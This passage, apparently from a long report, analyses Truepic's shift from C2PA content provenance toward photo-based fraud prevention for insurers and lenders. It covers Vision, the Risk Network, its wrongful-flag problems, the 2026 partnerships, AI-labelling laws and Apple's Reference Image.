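Two laws now require some of what Ibrahim hoped companies would do voluntarily. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the images, sound, video and text their AI systems generate so that software can recognise them as artificial. It also requires businesses and public bodies that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the law gives companies a few extra months to add the marking for systems already on the market.

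California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same date, after a postponement. The state adopted it in September 2024, and it applies to AI companies with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems make, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system. A later amendment extends the law to large platforms and to makers of cameras and phones. From January 2027 the platforms must tell users when a file carries provenance data and may not knowingly remove that data. From January 2028 the manufacturers must give buyers of new devices the option of embedding it.

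The platform rule could matter most to Truepic's public argument, because it addresses the failure the Washington Post found. It would make a signed photo more valuable to the person who took it, whichever company's software signed it.

The laws probably create less demand for Truepic's own products. AI companies need a way to mark their output. They can buy signing tools and certificates from Truepic, but they can also use free C2PA software, add their own watermarks or buy certificates from DigiCert. Phone makers can build the feature themselves, as Google has done. Neither law requires insurers or lenders to authenticate the photos their customers send in, which is the service most of Truepic's named customers were buying.

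## Truepic Vision and the turn to fraud prevention

Those insurers and lenders were buying Truepic Vision, which has been on sale since 2018. In *Verifying reality for the Enterprise market*, an undated post apparently from early 2025, Truepic announced that it would "focus exclusively" on Vision and keep its C2PA technology inside that product. It encouraged anyone else interested in the standard to start from the open specification on C2PA's website.

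### From request to report

Suppose a storm damages a roof. The insurer orders an inspection, and Vision sends the homeowner a link by text message or email. Without needing an account, the homeowner opens Truepic's camera in the Vision app or the phone's browser and follows on-screen prompts to submit particular photos, videos and answers. Truepic tests the submission, seals it cryptographically and sends it to the insurer with a report on any signs of fraud. An adjuster can then estimate the repair without visiting the house.

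*Fund draws faster, without added risk*, Truepic's page for construction lenders, gives a typical inspection time of ten minutes and a completion rate above 80%. The client pays for each inspection.

Truepic says it uses more than 50 tests. According to its *Case study*, some check the phone, including whether its operating system is secure and its sensor readings make sense. Others check the time and location data, or look for pictures of screens and for objects that appeared in earlier claims.

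Vision also uses AI to describe what the photos show. *Photo and video authentication for faster decisions*, Truepic's homepage in November 2026, illustrates this with a microwave. The software identifies the microwave's model and rates its condition as good, and the case is marked "Approved".

### Photographed screens and false locations

In a rebroadcast attack, as with the dented Honda, someone photographs a screen or a print instead of the real object. Vision looks for signs of this, but Truepic doesn't explain how the current test works. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details would help fraudsters. But Truepic also doesn't publish an error rate, which would help them much less.

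Location spoofing means feeding a phone false GPS coordinates, usually with an app, so that a photo taken in one country appears to come from another. Truepic looks for inconsistent location data and odd sensor behaviour. It also checks whether someone has removed the manufacturer's restrictions on the phone ("rooting" or "jailbreaking"), which makes false data easier to insert. Buchanan's attack on Google's camera app is a reason for caution about these checks, because it worked on a phone whose security reports should have exposed the tampering. The browser version of Truepic's camera may support fewer checks, since a website normally has less access to a phone than an installed app.

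The number of tests is little evidence of accuracy. The property data company Cotality, which resells the service, advertises "over 35" checks and "100% tamper-proof" data in its *Virtual Inspection*. No published evidence supports the claim that the data is completely tamper-proof.

### The Risk Network

Tests on a single inspection cannot reveal that the same phone was used the day before to send another insurer a claim under a different name. To address this, on 25 September 2025 Truepic (2025) announced the Risk Network, an opt-in network for Vision clients. When a member flags a phone, the network attaches the flag to an anonymous code for that phone and alerts other members if it turns up again.

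Truepic lists the signals behind the alerts: a rooted phone, a false location or time, several phones used for one inspection, or one phone used for several. Clients can add flags for behaviour such as photographing a screen, deleting an unusual number of photos or giving misleading answers.

In Truepic's fake-business example, a scammer abroad pretended to run several businesses to get sensitive consumer information, and used false GPS data to make one appear to be in the United States. Vision caught the false location at one client, and the network could then warn the next client the scammer approached. Truepic also describes a borrower who took out 70 loans worth $13 million on a property worth less than $1 million, using the same phone for every application. Those loans predate the network, whose shared alerts might have stopped them.

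The most detailed example, in the *Case study*, concerns false return claims against an unnamed manufacturer. More than 400 of them came from one phone. A "John Smith" would send a genuine photo of a defective product one day, and a "Jane Doe" would send another the next day, taken a few metres away with the same phone. Checking each photo's authenticity or provenance would not have exposed the fraud, because the photos were genuine. Truepic had to compare claims with one another to catch it, which is probably the best argument for its move beyond provenance.

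Truepic says the network draws on more than 40 million data points. These include suspicious phones, false locations, and associated addresses and emails, along with what Truepic calls "informational" data, so the total is not a count of frauds or of suspicious phones.

### When a flag is wrong

Most repeated use of a phone for inspections is innocent. In a sample of 350,000 phones from 2025, Truepic found that 57,400 had been used in more than one inspection and that 10,347 of those, about 3% of the whole sample, had been used to send material to more than one client. Truepic acknowledges that neither pattern proves fraud, since a builder may photograph a dozen projects with one phone.

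Some of the signals also conflict with how Truepic tells people to use the product. Its page for lenders says a borrower who is away from the site can pass the link to a contractor. The inspection may then involve two phones, which is one of the network's warning signs. Someone who buys a used phone could also inherit its previous owner's flag, depending on how Truepic identifies devices.

A wrongly flagged person has few obvious remedies. Truepic says that clients "will not know who, why, or what", only that a phone has a suspicious past. This protects privacy, but an insurer may be unable to tell an honest customer what went wrong. Truepic's descriptions of the network mention no way for people to see a flag or challenge it. In practice, they can ask the insurer for a manual review or a visit. *How image authenticity is accelerating returns, warranty, and recalls*, a Truepic post from 2026,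 describes suspicious claims going to review instead of straight to rejection, but each client decides how careful that review is. American credit bureaus must investigate when someone disputes an entry in their file, but it is unclear whether people have a similar right over a flag on their phone.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Vision or the Risk Network. Truepic's *About us* lists security and privacy certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but these cover how a company protects data. Truepic has not published how many fakes its products miss or how many honest customers they flag, which an insurer would want to know when choosing a product.

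### The 2026 deals

Two of the companies Truepic announced in 2026 use Vision themselves. On 17 February, Truepic (2026) reported that Aqua Finance, a Wisconsin lender that works with more than 5,000 dealers, contractors and retailers, was using Vision to confirm that the projects it finances were complete. The announcement included no results.

The phone case maker OtterBox uses Vision for warranty and protection plan claims. On 27 August Truepic (2026) said it had authenticated images for more than 100,000 OtterBox claims in under four months, and that customers took less than a minute on average to submit their pictures. This is good evidence that Vision can handle large numbers of ordinary consumers. Truepic did not report how many claims it flagged, how many OtterBox rejected or how many of those were fraudulent.

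The other deals put Vision inside software that insurers and lenders already use:

- **Verisk.** Since May, property insurers have been able to order Truepic inspections through Xactware, Verisk's software for managing and estimating claims. They need contracts with both companies. A link to ClaimSearch, Verisk's insurance claims database, was "coming soon" in June, and Truepic announced it on 29 September.
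- **Cotality.** On 23 June Truepic (2026) announced a link to two of Cotality's platforms for mortgage lenders, covering home equity loans, disaster damage and building work. It was due later in the year.
- **ISB Global Services.** Canadian insurers can order inspections through ISB's portal, as Truepic (2026) announced on 9 September.

With these deals, Truepic doesn't have to integrate its product with each insurer's systems separately. They make Vision available to insurers and lenders, but Truepic hasn't said how many have ordered inspections this way.

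The main published estimate of fraud prevented comes from the return claims in the *Case study*. Truepic attributed more than 2,000 false claims to at least eight groups and estimated that it had saved the manufacturer more than $1 million, or roughly $500 a claim. The estimate assumes that all the claims were false and that the manufacturer would otherwise have paid them. Truepic does not say how anyone confirmed these assumptions, and it later called the case "just one anecdote".

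Customers' own statements are mostly about speed. Ford's protection plan business says Vision eliminated 24% of its on-site inspections, which used to take one or two days. But Ryan Rosett, an executive quoted on Truepic's homepage, says his company detected fraud "multiple times" and cancelled the deals. Truepic's overall volume has clearly grown. It claimed millions of verified photos and videos in 2021 and more than 100 million on its homepage in November 2026, though it said "hundreds of millions" in press releases that autumn.

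### Nine months of "Visual Risk Intelligence"

Truepic changed its description of itself more than once. In an October 2024 press release, it called itself "the enterprise solution for digital content authenticity" and called Vision an "image fraud prevention solution" (Truepic, 2024). Fraud prevention was therefore Vision's purpose before it became the company's main message.

In September 2025, with the Risk Network, Truepic began calling itself "the enterprise leader of Visual Risk Intelligence in the AI era". It defined the term as authentic visual evidence combined with signals about devices, places and behaviour. It was still using the phrase in January 2026, when it appointed the former Walmart.com executive Kerry Whorton Cooper as an adviser and said that businesses were increasingly adopting its technology to fight retail, recall and warranty fraud (Truepic, 2026).

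The phrase last appears in the Cotality announcement of June 2026. The OtterBox announcement in August described Truepic as "the leader in image and video authentication", helping businesses "move faster without sacrificing trust". Although this wording moved back towards authentication, Truepic's customers had not changed, and its homepage that November was aimed at insurers, lenders, warranty companies and product recalls.

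The 2026 press releases also cover a narrower range of subjects. Truepic's press page for 2024 includes business news as well as items on the Mexican elections, Ballotpedia's candidates and a project with the German company G&L Systemhaus on signed video streams for European broadcasters. The 2026 releases are about customers, software partners, an adviser and an award. The four on Aqua Finance, Cotality, OtterBox and ISB describe authenticated images but do not mention C2PA, elections or journalism.

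### Lens and the C2PA steering committee

Truepic has probably stopped marketing Lens as a separate product. In December 2024, Truepic still offered it to app developers on a product page. Within months the company decided to focus on Vision, and by November 2026 its homepage promoted only Vision. Truepic does not seem to have announced the end of Lens, so existing customers may still have support.

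It is also unclear whether Truepic still sits on C2PA's steering committee. C2PA (2024) named it as a member that September, and Truepic still described itself as one in the early 2025 post. When TikTok joined in July 2026, C2PA (2026) did not list the other members. C2PA's news page has no announcement that Truepic has left, but this is weak evidence that it remains. The page also does not mention the departures of Arm and Twitter, which joined in 2021 and were not among the members C2PA named in September 2024.

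### Ibrahim's argument about AI decisions

Truepic continued to make its public argument. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) applied it to AI systems that make or influence decisions, from drone strikes to car insurance claims. Many of these decisions depend on pictures, and if the pictures are false, a fast system with little human oversight will repeat the mistake on a large scale. Ibrahim therefore argues that a verifiable connection to reality should become "a basic condition" of using AI for consequential decisions.

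He doubts that AI will learn to spot the fakes by itself, since fraudsters can use models that leave no mark, or can change a real photo's date or location. This is the article's most persuasive argument, because authentication at capture addresses false dates and locations.

Ibrahim's evidence that the problem is growing is less solid. He cites a Verisk survey in which 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were driving a rise in digital fraud, 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. Verisk's *The democratization of fraud* says the survey covered 300 claims professionals and 1,000 consumers. It recorded what they had seen and believed, not the share of claims that were false. Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) adds that 36% of consumers would consider altering a claim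 image or document, but this does not show how many had done so. Verisk also uses the survey to sell its image forensics, and it had been Truepic's partner since May. Ibrahim's article identifies his job at Truepic but does not mention the partnership.

He also cites a Gartner finding that 27% of organisations expect AI to make decisions mostly without human intervention by 2028. The finding doesn't show how many of those decisions would depend on photos.

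A bigger problem is that authentic pictures can still lead to bad decisions. The "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" photos were authentic, and an AI system that approved claims on that basis would have paid both. AI can also misinterpret a genuine photo. In a drone strike this is probably the greater danger, since armed forces often collect their own footage rather than rely on pictures from strangers.

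Ibrahim doesn't explain what a system should do with an unsigned picture. An insurer can ask the customer to take another one, but an aid agency using AI to sort disaster reports often can't, and ignoring unsigned pictures would hurt people with older phones, as WITNESS warned in 2019. Ibrahim's position has become firmer. In 2024 he recommended financial incentives to the Senate as a way to avoid new mandates, and now he wants companies and governments to "ensure" that the evidence is authentic. Truepic would benefit if they did, though Ibrahim notes that other companies offer the technology too.

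### Why Truepic turned to fraud prevention

Truepic attributes the turn to demand. In the early 2025 post, it reported an "unprecedented surge" over the previous year and named Equifax, Dun & Bradstreet, EXL and Ford among its customers. Equifax, EXL and Ford were already on its 2021 customer list. Truepic's existing business is the best-supported explanation, because these companies paid for inspections whether or not any social network displayed Content Credentials.

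Growing AI fraud probably helped sales. Industry executives were still warning in October 2026 that fake claims were outpacing their defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026). But the frauds that Truepic describes in most detail relied on photographed screens, false locations, fake serial numbers and reused phones, none of which requires an image generator. AI may have made insurers more worried about photos in general, and so more willing to pay for protection against older tricks.

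Slow adoption by platforms is another plausible reason for the change, but this is an inference. Ibrahim had told the Senate that consumer platforms lacked a financial reason to use credentials, and later tests showed that many of them still lost or ignored the data. Truepic has not given this reason, and in the post announcing the change it praised the progress that OpenAI, YouTube, Samsung and others were making with C2PA.

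That progress could have been a reason for Truepic to leave the market for signing tools, though the best-known examples came too late to have caused the decision. Google announced signing in the Pixel 10 in August 2025, and Truepic's *Visual risk is growing* called this "a significant turning point". In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it met C2PA's conformance rules, added Google's hidden watermarks to its images and opened a public tool for checking them. Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro that September. Truepic may have expected these moves, since Google and OpenAI had both joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, but it has not said so.

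Apple's "Reference Image" feature lets the company authenticate photos without Truepic. The camera sensor signs the raw image before it leaves the hardware (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). Apple's servers later check that signature, produce a viewable picture and sign it again. A startup that sells software could hardly match this, because it doesn't make the sensor.

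Reference Image is much less useful to an insurer. It does not rely on location data, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. An insurer that received a Reference Image would still need to check where the customer took the picture and whether someone had used the same phone to file other claims under different names.
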